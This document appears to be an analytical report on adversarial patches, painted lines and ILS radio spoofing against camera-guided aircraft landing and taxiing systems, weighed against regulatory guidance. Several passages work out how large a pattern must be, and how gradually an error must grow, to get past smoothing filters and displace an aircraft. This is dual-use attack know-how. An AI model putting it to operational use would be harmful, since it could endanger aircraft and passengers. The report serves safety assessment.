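Du and colleagues measured success by the objectness score, the network's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a box contains an object. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a detection. The results below compare each car's average score with and without the printed pattern.

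| Place | Pattern | Car and conditions | Reduction in average objectness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Roof patch | Grey, parked, sun | 75% |
| Street, 40 m | Roof patch | Grey, parked, shade | 75% |
| Street, 40 m | Roof patch | Grey, moving | 66% |
| Street, 40 m | Roof patch | White, parked, sun | 72% |
| Street, 40 m | Roof patch | White, parked, shade | 80% |
| Street, 40 m | Roof patch | White, moving | 71% |
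| Street, 40 m | Ground strips | Grey, parked, sun | 57% |
| Street, 40 m | Ground strips | White, parked, sun | 25% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof patch | Grey, parked, sun | 49% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof patch | White, parked, sun | 25% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof patch | Blue, parked, shade | 79% |

The grey and white cars allow a rough comparison of the two heights. For parked cars in sunlight, the reduction fell from 75 to 49 per cent for the grey car and from 72 to 25 per cent for the white one. Distance may explain part of the difference, but the scene, the camera and the pattern also changed. The blue car's patch still worked well from 60 metres.

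Another weakness of the trial is that Du and colleagues didn't print any random patterns for comparison, so part of the effect could come from just covering the roof. They did test random patterns digitally. In the car-park pictures, these reduced objectness by 51 per cent on average, as much as the printed patches did on the grey and white cars there. The two averages are calculated slightly differently, but the similarity makes the results for those cars poor evidence that the computed pattern mattered. The street results are stronger evidence, because a random roof pattern reduced objectness by only 29 per cent in the digital test there.

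*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) uses the same designs. Its digital results are new, but its physical results are taken, with credit, from Du and colleagues. The two publications therefore describe one physical trial, and counting it twice would overstate the evidence.

In the digital test, the strips around the car reduced objectness by 85.51 per cent and the roof patch by 72.59 per cent. When the patterns were printed, the roof patch worked better than the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which a person on the street can't control as precisely as a program can. A roof patch stays in the same position on the car as it moves. This explanation is plausible, but the physical comparison includes only two tests of the strips.

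A runway doesn't move, so a pattern beside one would stay in the right position for as long as it lasted. The attacker would still have to lay it out accurately, and the camera's viewing angle would change.

The digital ranking also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, a standard score for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. It was 56.2 per cent without a pattern, 7.5 with the strips and 6.0 with the roof patch, so the roof patch was already slightly more effective by this measure. A random roof pattern alone lowered the score to 20.0 per cent.

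Adding simulated weather to the calculation produced a similar conflict between the two measures. In every comparison in both studies, patterns prepared for rain, fog and other changes reduced objectness less than patterns prepared without them. But in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons using average precision, the weather-prepared patterns lowered average precision more. The evidence doesn't show that preparing for weather is useless, and nobody in these trials filmed a printed pattern in rain or fog.

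In a digital test, Woo and Lee smoothed the strips to different degrees. The most effective version reduced objectness by about 81 per cent, strips smoothed to nearly a single colour reduced it by 47 per cent, and random strips reduced it by 21 per cent. Much of the effect on this network therefore didn't depend on fine detail, so losing detail with distance would make such a pattern weaker but not necessarily harmless.

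### Patterns meant for several scales

A patch at the aiming point appears to grow more than sixfold late in the approach, and the stop-sign trials covered a similar change in size. In the stationary tests, the signs looked eight times larger at 5 feet than at 40, but close cropping removed most of that difference before the images reached the classifier. The later detector trial used uncropped video of a sign growing in view, and the sign still fooled YOLO v2 in most frames. A change of scale alone is therefore not strong protection if the pattern is large enough throughout.

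*CBA* (2023) describes APPA, an earlier aerial attack method that adapts a patch to changing physical conditions and different scales. It criticises APPA and similar methods for being too weak and for requiring the attacker to cover the target itself. It also notes that most attacks on aerial detectors are still digital.

The longest distances in this literature come from TNO, a Dutch research institute. Its 2024 paper *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, tested an attack on another YOLOv3 network using existing footage of nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles at about 16 kilometres per hour. The vehicles were filmed from 1,000 to 5,000 metres away, and the experiment used footage up to 4,500 metres.

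Van Lier and colleagues tested a digital attack, in which a program added the same faint pattern to each entire frame after the camera had recorded it. They calculated the pattern from infrared footage at 1,500 metres and applied it to footage at seven other distances. It reduced mean average precision by 88.6 per cent on average, while random noise of the same strength reduced it by less than 1 per cent. At 4,500 metres the pattern reduced mean average precision to zero, but the network had found very little at that distance even without the attack.

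These results could easily lead readers to overestimate how far away a printed patch can work. The pattern filled the frame and kept all its detail at every distance, whereas a printed one would have looked smaller as the distance increased, just as the vehicle did.

The study does offer useful evidence about transfer between networks. The researchers trained separate networks for daytime infrared, night-time infrared and visible light, and a pattern calculated for one reduced another's average precision by only 2 to 42 per cent. The visible-light pattern transferred worst, reducing average precision by 7 per cent on the daytime infrared network and 2 per cent on the night-time one. Woo and Lee also cite evidence from 2024 that differences in how cameras process an image can strongly affect how well a printed patch works. A pattern that works on a researcher's camera may therefore fail on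 the aircraft's, even if both cameras feed the same network.

### Single frames, whole passes and motion blur

Most of these trials report how often a network was wrong in single frames, or how much its average confidence fell. An attacker needs an effect that lasts for a whole pass, meaning one complete approach to the pattern. How these results translate to a whole pass depends on how the system combines its frames.

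In the outdoor test of the poster, YOLO v2 missed the stop sign in 156 of 215 frames. A majority vote over the whole video would therefore have missed the sign too, contrary to what Lu and colleagues had expected in 2017. A system that needed only one detection in every ten frames would be much harder to fool. If frames were independent, each with a 72.5 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 4 per cent.

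Successive frames aren't independent, however. Eykholt and colleagues observed that the sticker attack did especially badly once part of the sign had left the picture, so its failures came in groups. Its successes probably did too, which would make long runs of missed detections more common than the simple calculation suggests. Averages such as those of Du and colleagues don't show this grouping. Woo and Lee mention a 2024 patch attack that disrupted both the detection of objects and their tracking between frames, so tracking software isn't automatically a defence.

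An attack on a landing system can also succeed only in part. An attacker succeeds completely if a network misses a stop sign, but slightly wrong angles from a runway network may cause no trouble. Suppose a pattern shifts the estimated position by the same amount in 40 per cent of frames and has no effect in the rest. A filter that averages the frames would pass on 40 per cent of the shift. A filter that rejects sudden jumps might discard the shift altogether, or might lock on to the false position if the affected frames were consecutive. None of the printed-patch trials tested how such filters respond.

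Du and colleagues found that movement made little difference to the white car, whose objectness fell by 71 per cent when it was moving and 72 per cent when it was parked in the sun. The grey car's fell by 66 per cent when moving and 75 per cent when parked in the sun. The researchers didn't measure motion blur separately, and these figures don't isolate it because the camera stayed still and the lighting also varied while the cars moved.

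The drives towards stop signs are more informative about taxiing. The car reached 9 metres per second, close to the 10 in the earlier taxiing example, and the patterns still worked in most frames. However, the car often moved more slowly, and a sign ahead blurs less than a marking on the ground just in front of the camera. For landing, the main gap is that none of these trials tested the blur caused by the aircraft's rotation.

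### How close the trials come to an approach

The table compares the printed patterns with four possible views from an aircraft. The angle is between the line of sight and the patterned surface, so at 90 degrees the camera faces the pattern directly. The apparent sizes for the aerial trial are calculated assuming the camera was directly above the car.

| Pattern and view | Apparent size per 100 m of distance | Angle to the surface |
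|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, stationary tests, 1.5 to 12 m | 50 to 6.2 m | 90°, down to 30° at the closest distance |
| Stop sign, start of the drive, 76 m | 1.0 m | Nearly 90° |
| Stop sign, start of the detector test, 9 m | 8.3 m | Nearly 90° |
| Roof patch from 40 m | 3.0 × 2.1 m | Steep |
| Roof patch from 60 m | 2.0 × 1.4 m | Nearly 90° |
| Flat 10 m square at the aiming point, from the decision height | 0.86 × 0.045 m | 3° |
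| The same square from 300 m | 3.3 × 0.17 m | 3° |
| Flat 10 m square under the approach, just before it leaves the picture | 6.6 × 2.6 m | 23° |
| Flat 1 m square, 10 m in front of a taxiing camera | 9.6 × 2.8 m | 17° |

From the decision height, the square at the aiming point looks less than half as wide as the roof patch did from 60 metres, and about one-thirtieth as tall. A flat pattern would have to be about 23 metres wide and 310 metres long to look as wide and as tall as that roof patch. The ground strips had an effect at a smaller apparent width, 0.5 metres per 100 metres of distance. For a pattern's apparent height to match even that width, it would have to be about 110 metres long.

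An overhead trial can't replace a test at a 3-degree viewing angle, because the pattern appears at its full length from above but at only about one-nineteenth of that length at 3 degrees. The most oblique view in the stop-sign tests was 30 degrees to the surface, where the sign still appeared half its full width, and the camera was only 1.5 metres away. Most surfaces also look shinier at shallow angles, so sunlight reflecting off coated paper or wet paint could wash out colours that look clear from above. The published trials didn't measure this effect.

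Runways are also much larger targets than cars. The roof patch covered about one square metre, or roughly an eighth of a typical car's outline. Covering the same share of the Melbourne runway would take a patch of more than 10,000 square metres. The tasks differ too, because a car detector only has to decide whether a car is there and where to draw its box, while a landing network has to measure the edges of a runway that fills much of its input. A patch in the middle of the runway may leave those edges untouched.

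The other two views from an aircraft are closer to the trials. A pattern under the approach looks at least as tall as the roof patch did from 60 metres, but for less than a second before it drops out of the example camera's picture. In front of a taxiing aircraft, a pattern only 1 metre square looks larger than the roof patch did in either aerial test. The taxiing view is still at a shallower angle than any of the trials, and the network has a different task, but the printed-patch evidence supports an attack on taxiing much better than one on landing.

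A brief search of preprints in late 2026 found no trial in which an approaching aircraft filmed a printed pattern on a real runway. The nearest recent title, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), concerns patterns seen from almost directly overhead. A runway trial may exist in a journal, or in a company or military report, so the search is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Cost may be one reason for the gap. Du and colleagues had to leave out some combinations of light and movement because civil aviation approval and staff were expensive, even though they were flying only a drone over a car park.

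## Tests on complete systems, instruments and pilots

An attack that fools a vision network matters only if it changes how the vehicle moves. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a complete aircraft vision system in flight. The nearest evidence comes from tests on production cars, small drones, the radio system that guides many airliner landings, and airline pilots in a simulator.

### Cars with their software intact

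*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an early successful attack on a commercial product. The researchers altered speed-limit signs without knowing how the car's sign-recognition system worked internally, and the signs consistently fooled it in real driving.

In later tests on a larger range of commercial systems, some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system but didn't carry over well to others. Overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested.

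One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of each sign they detect. If one detection is enough to store a sign, an attack that hides the sign has to work in every frame, while an attack that creates a false sign may need to work only once. In the sticker trial by Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 detected false stop signs in as few as 25 per cent of frames. If frames were independent, that rate would give a 94 per cent chance of at least one false detection in ten frames. Requiring at least three detections in ten frames before storing a sign would reduce the chance of storing a false one to 47 per cent.

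A landing system can keep a detected runway in memory in the same way. A pattern meant to hide the runway would have to work before the first detection, when a flat 10-metre patch at the aiming point is still less than one pixel high. Memory gives less protection against a false position, because the system has to keep measuring the runway's position throughout the descent.

A misread sign doesn't necessarily change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which an attack made a network miss its targets more than 70 per cent of the time but could still fail to affect a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites Sato and colleagues, who used patches on the road surface to make automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time.

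The lane-centring attack is the closer match to taxiing. If false guidance turns an aircraft 5 degrees away from the centreline at 10 metres per second, it moves sideways at 0.87 metres per second. If the pilot takes 2.5 seconds to react, the aircraft is already 2.2 metres off the line, more than the 1.5 metres that Boeing allowed TaxiNet. With 3 metres of spare pavement beside the wheels, the pilot would have less than a second left to steer back.

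Other parts of the software can override a network's output. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked several complete driving programs in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. Some attacks made a network predict a wrong stop or steering command, but in some programs the controller or a rule based on satellite position overrode the command. An attack on an aircraft would have to overcome any similar check against another sensor.

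However, *AD²* (2026) reports that disturbing only some of the frames made driving in CARLA significantly worse. The attacks simulated interference with the camera signal, for example by sound or electromagnetic waves, and targeted end-to-end systems, which use learned models to turn images into driving commands. Such systems may have fewer separate steps that can limit the effect of a bad frame. Daedalean's landing system is closer to the driving systems with separate tracking and control, because it has a geometric calculation and a filter after the network.

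### Drones that follow people

The closest published test on flying vehicles is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which attacked drones that follow a person by camera. The drone's network draws a box around the person, and the control software moves the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The attack used an umbrella printed with a pattern that made the box shrink. The software responded as if the person were moving away and flew the drone closer.

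The researchers built a drone for the experiment and computed patterns for networks whose internals they knew. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each movement of the drone changed the next picture, so the pattern had to keep working as the drone approached. Every attack in these tests brought the drone close enough for someone to capture it, crash it or interfere with its sensors at short range.

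Xie and colleagues also tested three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without knowing how their software works. They report that the attack worked on these drones and that their demonstrations ended in captures or crashes. This is evidence that an attack through the camera can move a finished product.

The conditions were far easier for the attacker than on a landing approach. The drones typically followed their target from within 20 metres. At that distance, an umbrella 1 metre wide looks as large as a 58-metre object from the decision height. The attacker could also hold the umbrella so that it faced the camera. The drones controlled their distance from the target using only the size of the box, whereas Daedalean's software calculates a position from six measurements and a known runway width.

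### From wrong frames to a displaced aircraft

A simple smoothing filter illustrates how an error in the network's output reaches the aircraft. After each frame, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the latest measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest measurement − old estimate)

If k is 0.1, each new frame closes a tenth of the gap. Suppose the camera takes six frames a second and a pattern shifts the measured sideways position by 10 metres.

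| Consecutive wrong frames | Time | Error in the filtered position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 1.0 m |
| 6 | 1 s | 4.7 m |
| 15 | 2.5 s | 7.9 m |
| 30 | 5 s | 9.6 m |

Once the pattern stops working, the error falls by nearly half every second. One wrong frame therefore has very little effect, but an error that stays consistent for two or three seconds passes through the filter almost in full. A real aircraft's filter would probably also use motion sensors and give less weight to uncertain measurements, so these figures only show the general behaviour.

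The aircraft responds more slowly than the estimate does. If the autopilot corrects sideways errors at 1.5 metres per second, the aircraft can drift at most 4 metres during the 2.6 seconds when a 10-metre patch at the aiming point appears more than ten pixels high. Drifting from the centre of a 45-metre-wide runway to its edge would take 15 seconds, so the attack would have to begin at about the 200-foot decision height and work without interruption.

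Height errors have a larger effect on where the aircraft lands. On a 3-degree path, each metre of height error moves the point where the path meets the ground by 19 metres. If the system overestimated the aircraft's height by 16 metres throughout the approach, the path would meet the ground at the threshold instead of 305 metres beyond it.

Many filters also reject measurements that differ too much from what they predict. With a limit of 3 metres, the filter above would reject a sudden 10-metre shift. It would accept a shift that grew by 25 centimetres per frame, because each measurement would differ from the old estimate by no more than 2.5 metres. After 40 frames, or nearly seven seconds, the filtered position would be wrong by almost 8 metres. A 10-metre patch stays more than ten pixels high for less than seven seconds, whether it is at the aiming point or under the approach.

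The result also depends on how the error changes as the aircraft responds. If the network always places the aircraft 5 metres too far right, the controller steers left until the estimate reads zero, and the aircraft settles 5 metres left of the centreline. If the network's estimate stays at 5 metres right wherever the aircraft is, the controller keeps steering left and the aircraft never settles. The second error is more dangerous but easier to detect, because the estimate doesn't change when the aircraft steers.

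A false line on a taxiway produces the first kind of error without any computation. As the aircraft steers towards the line, the line moves across the picture exactly as a real centreline would. A computed patch may not have this advantage, because its effect on the network can change unpredictably as the view changes.

### Spoofing the landing radio

In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) steered simulated landings off course by imitating the ILS's radio signals (spoofing). The receiver compares two tones in each beam to work out how far the aircraft is from the correct path. It cannot check who sent the signal, and a strong enough false signal overpowers the real one.

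A constant false reading would soon arouse suspicion, because the cockpit needle would stay still however the aircraft turned. The researchers therefore made the attack closed-loop. Their software took the aircraft's current position, calculated what the needle would show if the correct path were where the attacker wanted it, and adjusted the false signal to match. The calculation took less than 5 milliseconds on average, so the needle responded believably to the aircraft's movements.

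They tested this with X-Plane's automatic landing function and handheld aviation receivers. One transmitter produced the real signal and another the false one, and the software fed the resulting readings to the simulated cockpit. They ran five landings for each setting. Shifting the path sideways by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 degrees moved the touchdown by about 18, 35 and 52 metres. On a runway 45 metres wide, the smallest shift would put the aircraft down close to the edge, and the other two would put it down off the runway.

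These sideways results agree with the geometry. The antenna for sideways guidance stands beyond the far end of the runway, and a line from it angled 0.5 degrees away from the runway centreline is about 17 metres off centre after 2 kilometres.

The vertical result is harder to explain. When the researchers lowered the glide path from 3 degrees to 2.9, the aircraft landed almost 800 metres beyond the touchdown zone. A straight path with the same end point meets the ground in the same place at either angle, so most of the 800 metres probably comes from how the spoofing software or the simulated autopilot behaved near the ground. Another aircraft might land somewhere else.

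The attack started long before the last few seconds of the approach. The sideways beam extends about 35 kilometres from the touchdown zone, a distance that takes about eight minutes to fly at 140 knots. The software began transmitting as the aircraft entered the final approach, before the needle had centred, so the needle didn't jump suddenly. The autopilot then followed a smooth path to the wrong place. A painted pattern becomes legible much later and can't adjust itself.

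Sathaye and colleagues ran their over-the-air tests in a shielded laboratory, with the receiver 2 metres from the transmitters. They did not test a real aircraft, and they acknowledge that an aircraft's construction and antenna position would affect the power needed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the receivers accept false signals and that a simulated autopilot follows them, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve at an airport.

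### Paint or radio?

The cost of equipment would not rule out a radio attack. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues estimate in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020) that even a high-end set-up could cost less than $15,000. The materials for a painted pattern might be cheaper, but computing, testing and placing it would take considerable work.

| | False landing-radio signal | Painted or printed pattern for a landing aircraft |
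|---|---|---|
| Possible targets in 2026 | Aircraft that use the ILS, which is already common | Prototypes and research systems |
| Access | A radio link to the aircraft | The runway or nearby ground |
| Time available | Minutes | Seconds, unless the pattern is very large |
| Response to the aircraft's movements | Software can adjust the signal continuously | The pattern stays the same |
| Knowledge of the target | The signal format is public | Details of the network, or a good substitute |
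| Best evidence of effect | Real receivers and simulated automatic landings | No published test on an approach |
| Evidence left behind | None on the ground once transmission stops | The pattern itself |

For an attacker who wants to misdirect an airliner's landing today, a pattern is worse than a radio attack in almost every way. Its one advantage is that nobody needs to operate it when the aircraft arrives. A radio attacker has to transmit throughout the approach, and investigators may be able to locate the transmitter during that time.

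The comparison could change as camera systems spread. Some airfields where aircraft would use them may have no ILS to spoof. On an aircraft with both a camera and an ILS receiver, the camera could also reveal a false radio signal, so an attacker might need to deceive both at once. Fooling the camera would then be more useful to the attacker, but the whole attack would be harder.

The ILS doesn't guide aircraft along taxiways, so spoofing its radio signals can't replace a visual attack on a taxiing aircraft. An attacker who wants a camera-guided aircraft to leave a taxiway would therefore have more reason to use a false line.

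### Thirty pilots under simulated attack

Smith and colleagues tested how pilots respond when their instruments give false information. Thirty pilots with current or recent qualifications on the Airbus A320 each flew a familiarisation flight and then three flights under attack. One attack set off false terrain warnings about 500 feet above the ground. Another created false aircraft, which triggered collision warnings. The third moved the ILS glide path so that it met the ground 2.05 kilometres too far along the runway.

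| Attack | Immediate response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| False terrain warning | 20 went around and 10 landed | 12 switched the system off |
| False collision warnings | All but one followed the instructions while the system was giving them | 26 reduced the alert level, and 11 of these turned the system off completely |
| False glide path | 26 went around and 4 landed | 25 of the 26 would not trust the glide path on another approach |

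In the glide-path test, all 30 pilots noticed a problem. Twenty-six went around, meaning they abandoned the approach and climbed away. They did so at an average height of 930 feet (283 metres), with just over a minute left before touchdown. The other four could see that they were too high, corrected the approach by eye and landed.

On their next approach, nine of the 26 pilots used satellite navigation, eight used only the ILS beam for sideways guidance and six flew by sight. The remaining three used other radio aids or directions from air traffic control. The false signal was still present, but the disruption ended because the pilots found another source of guidance.

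Many of the pilots noticed the error from the lights beside the runway. These show two red and two white when an aircraft is on the correct path, and four white when it is much too high. The lights don't depend on the radio signal, so the attack didn't affect them.

A pilot with a camera aid would have the same check at runways with these lights. At their usual settings, the lights change when the aircraft is about a sixth of a degree off the path, which is a height error of about 3.4 metres at the decision height. A pilot could therefore detect a much smaller error than the 107 metres in the experiment. The lights don't show sideways errors, but in clear weather a pilot would easily see that an aircraft 18 metres off centre is nearly in line with the edge of a 45-metre runway.

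Camera systems like Daedalean's are meant for clear weather. With 4 kilometres of visibility, a pilot at 140 knots could see the runway for nearly a minute before reaching the aiming point. A pilot landing by radio guidance in fog may not see it until the last few seconds. Pilots are therefore a better safeguard against attacks on the camera than against attacks on the radio guidance, as long as the camera is used only when the pilot can also see the runway.

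The experiment probably overestimates how often pilots notice an attack. The participants knew that the study was about cyber attacks, and the glide-path error was large. On the other hand, they flew alone, and a second pilot might have noticed the problem sooner. They also used general-purpose controls, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. Twenty-eight said they would respond to the glide-path attack in the same way in a real aircraft.

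Pilots also turned off the terrain warning because its false alarms distracted them, and none of those who did would have trusted it later in the flight. If an attack repeatedly disturbed a camera aid, pilots might turn that off too. This would stop the false guidance but also remove a useful check on the radio.

### A go-around or a displaced landing

A forced go-around is much easier to cause than a displaced landing. The attacker only has to make the camera's guidance disappear, fluctuate or disagree with another instrument. The error can point in any direction, and it doesn't matter if the pilot notices. Sathaye and colleagues found a similar difference in radio attacks. A weaker type of false signal made the needle oscillate, which hinders precise control, but they judged it suitable for disrupting a landing at the last minute.

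To displace a landing, the error must keep pushing the aircraft in a harmful direction and be large enough to matter, but change gradually enough to pass the filter. Nothing else in the cockpit must reveal it in time. A pattern that makes a network miss the runway in most frames could therefore be very effective at forcing go-arounds but unable to move the touchdown point.

The harm differs just as much. Smith and colleagues estimate that, at January 2019 prices, a Boeing 737-800 burns about $77 of extra fuel on a missed approach and $139 on the second attempt. They cite a British estimate that diverting to another airport costs £10,000 to £80,000. A go-around is routine, but it becomes more serious if the aircraft is short of fuel or the warning comes very late. A landing 35 metres from the centreline could destroy the aircraft.

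Both outcomes become more dangerous without a pilot. In the glide-path test, the pilots compared the needle with the lights, the charts and the view outside, then chose another way to land. Software would need some of those alternatives and a rule for when to stop trusting the camera. If the rule is too loose, the software may accept a false position, and if it is too strict, the aircraft may abandon a safe landing because of ordinary glare or a worn marking.

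A go-around also helps little if the aircraft has no other guidance, because the pattern would still be on the ground when the aircraft came back, and the camera might fail again at the same point. An aircraft that lands itself because its pilot is incapacitated would need another sensor or another runway before its fuel ran out.

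## What aviation engineers and regulators say about these attacks

Engineers who build landing systems may have a product to sell, and security researchers build careers on finding weaknesses. An expert's opinion on an attack therefore deserves more weight if the expert knows the system, gives reasons others can check, and has tried the attack or something close to it.

### What official documents ask manufacturers to consider

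EASA's concept paper deals with attackers directly. It covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems to later guidance. It asks manufacturers to identify security risks that could affect safety, document how they will reduce them, and check that the measures work. They should consider three kinds of attack:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for small changes to a network's input that cause large changes in its output.
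- In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data to change what the network learns.
- In an oracle attack, the attacker feeds the network many chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare another attack.

A painted pattern most closely resembles an evasion attack, though repainting a runway threshold is a larger change than the term usually implies. The aircraft-security rules on which EASA builds concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". Painting a line on a taxiway involves no electronic interaction, so a manufacturer could follow those rules carefully without considering such an attack. The concept paper's own objective is broader and covers any specific threat that machine learning introduces.

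EASA also wants manufacturers to test a trained network with "adversarial" cases, which fall outside the written requirements but may still disrupt the network. It suggests using an optimisation program that imitates an attacker by searching for harmful inputs, which the manufacturer can add to the training data. Elboher and colleagues ran a similar search on Airbus's stored taxiing images. Such a search is little help in assessing attacks that use paint unless it is limited to changes that paint could cause.

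The agency admits that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It expects protections for machine-learning systems to lose effectiveness faster than those for conventional avionics, and wants machine-learning systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

The GE study by Paul and colleagues, which the FAA published in July 2026 without adopting it as policy, mostly leaves out attackers. It requires training data to cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations", which excludes deliberate alterations. It also requires training data to be free of malicious samples, which protects against data poisoning but not against someone who later alters a runway.

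Two of the study's other safeguards could help against an altered runway: a filter that rejects pictures unlike the training data, and an alarm that sounds when the estimates from all three cameras disagree for ten consecutive cycles. A false centreline could get past both. It looks much like the lines in the training data, so the filter is unlikely to reject it, and if all three networks follow it, their estimates will agree.

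The alarm could also be slow. The requirement doesn't specify the length of a cycle. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training pictures, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second would cover half a kilometre before the alarm sounded. However, Paul and colleagues present the three-camera design as a simple example, so these gaps are not flaws in a product. They also don't explain how to define an abnormal picture, and any filter against attack patterns would need that definition.

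Daedalean has worked with both regulators. Balduzzi and colleagues placed blurred squares and "targeted patches" on crops of runway images to measure how sensitive the landing network was to each change. They also mapped which parts of the picture most affected its output on approaches at Brno, Buochs and in Florida. These tests help in assessing an attack because they show where a pattern might matter, but an attack trial would also search for the pattern that does the most harm.

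Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report on a joint EASA and Daedalean project in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Their example is a camera system that detects other aircraft. An earlier joint report, from 2020, used landing guidance. They say it is essential to check that a network's inputs match the conditions identified during development, because otherwise nobody can guarantee its performance on new images. A runway with an adversarial pattern on it may fail that check. If the check misses the pattern, the guarantee no longer applies and nobody on board knows it.

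In their passages on attackers, the EASA concept paper and the GE study neither call painted or printed attacks impractical nor report a trial of one. The engineers may not have considered such attacks, may have thought them too unlikely to mention, or may have left them to airport security, which has its own rules.

### Does it matter whether a disturbance is deliberate?

Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) take a third position, which does not depend on whether attacks are practical. They argue in *AFE 87* that for robustness it is "largely irrelevant" whether an attacker or nature has altered a network's input, because a system that overreacts to small changes is unsafe in both cases. *AFE 87* reports on a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research body at Texas A&M University. The project's members came from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell,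 Saab, Thales, NASA and the FAA.

This position has wide industry support, but it comes from a review of published research and the members' own expertise, not from experiments on aircraft. Whether it is right depends on the kind of evidence a manufacturer has about its network.

Redman and colleagues define robustness for a network that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a sideways position, as follows:

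|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ δ whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, Δ is a change to it, f(x) is the network's output, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change as a single number. The formula means that no change of size ε or less can move the output by more than δ. A stricter version, |f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖, limits how far the output can move in proportion to the size of the change, where K is the network's greatest sensitivity.

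The formulas have no term for who or what caused Δ. If a manufacturer can prove that its network satisfies one of them, the cause doesn't matter, because no attacker can exceed the limit with a change of the permitted size.

The difficulty is measuring the size of a change. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. Another is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The table compares three invented changes to a 128-by-128 grey crop, the size that Daedalean's second network receives, with brightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

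| Change to the crop | Largest change to one pixel | Root of the summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every pixel, typically 0.01 | about 0.04 | 1.3 |
| A patch of four pixels, each changed by 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A line one pixel wide and 43 pixels long, each changed by 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

The patch is about fifteen times larger than faint noise by the first measure, but no larger by the second. A proof that covers changes of up to 0.05 per pixel would therefore protect against the noise but not the patch or the line. With the second measure and a K of 5 metres per unit, the noise or the patch could shift the position estimate by up to about 6 metres, and the line could shift it by up to almost 20.

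A manufacturer can't keep reducing K until the line no longer affects the network. Redman and colleagues point out that a network with no sensitivity would ignore every change in its input. A landing network has to respond when the aircraft actually moves sideways, and a taxiing network has to follow lines. Redman and colleagues add that two robust-training methods they reviewed offer no useful guidance on choosing ε.

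A proof of this kind is hard to obtain for large networks, and manufacturers rely more on tests with sample pictures, where the cause of a disturbance matters a great deal. EASA's concept paper gives the usual statistical guarantee as P(G < ε) > 1 − δ, where G is the gap between a network's average error on its training data and its expected error on new data. The gap stays below ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ, and both symbols now stand for statistical tolerances. EASA warns that the errors described by the guarantee are averages. The guarantee also assumes that the data come at random from the expected operating conditions, which doesn't hold for patterns chosen by an attacker.

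Suppose a certain arrangement of rubber marks and shadows misleads a network on one approach in ten million. A fleet that flies 100,000 approaches a year would encounter it about once a century. But if an attacker discovers the arrangement and paints it on a runway, every aircraft with that network may encounter it there until somebody removes the paint. The risk then depends on how often people attempt such an attack and how often they succeed, and the natural rate doesn't help estimate either.

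In the taxiing experiment by Julian and colleagues, calculated pixel changes took the aircraft off the taxiway, but random ones within the same limit never did. A manufacturer that tested only with random noise might have approved the network. Redman and colleagues concede that adversarial examples are unlikely to occur on their own.

Deliberate and natural disturbances also affect backup equipment differently. If three networks each made a serious error in one picture in a thousand, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in only one picture in a billion. But every forward-facing camera can see a false line in front of the aircraft, so the errors are no longer independent. Glare and worn paint can cause shared errors too, and EASA suggests that manufacturers check whether the errors of supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated. An attacker, however, can choose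 a pattern because it misleads all the networks.

Attackers can also adapt to retraining, unlike accidental hazards such as tyre marks. If a manufacturer retrains its network to resist one pattern, an attacker can look for another. Redman and colleagues expect the first networks in commercial aviation to stay fixed after training. That makes the networks harder to corrupt with new data, but it also gives attackers plenty of time to study them.

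The institute's position is more convincing for coarse alterations than for computed patches. In simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, an ordinary painted strip caused a taxiing network to steer the aircraft off the runway, with no attacker involved. A manufacturer that tests its network with stray lines, covered markings and old paint will find weaknesses that an attacker could also use, and fixing them helps prevent both accidental failures and attacks.

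Some safeguards outside the network also work the same way whether glare or paint caused the error. Redman and colleagues conclude that a separate monitor could keep an aircraft safe if it detects dangerous outputs and intervenes quickly enough. Such a monitor may still miss a false position that changes slowly and stays within plausible limits. In 2020, Redman and colleagues thought that machine-learning systems might work well in advisory roles but needed more research before safety-critical use.

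### Six arguments against a practical attack

There are six arguments that physical attacks on aircraft are impractical, and each can be judged separately, regardless of who makes it.

The most familiar objection is that airports control access to their grounds. Security researchers can reply that the land under an approach is often outside the fence, and that activists got onto the airfield even at RAF Brize Norton. At a busy airport, access control is therefore better at limiting how long an alteration lasts than at preventing one.

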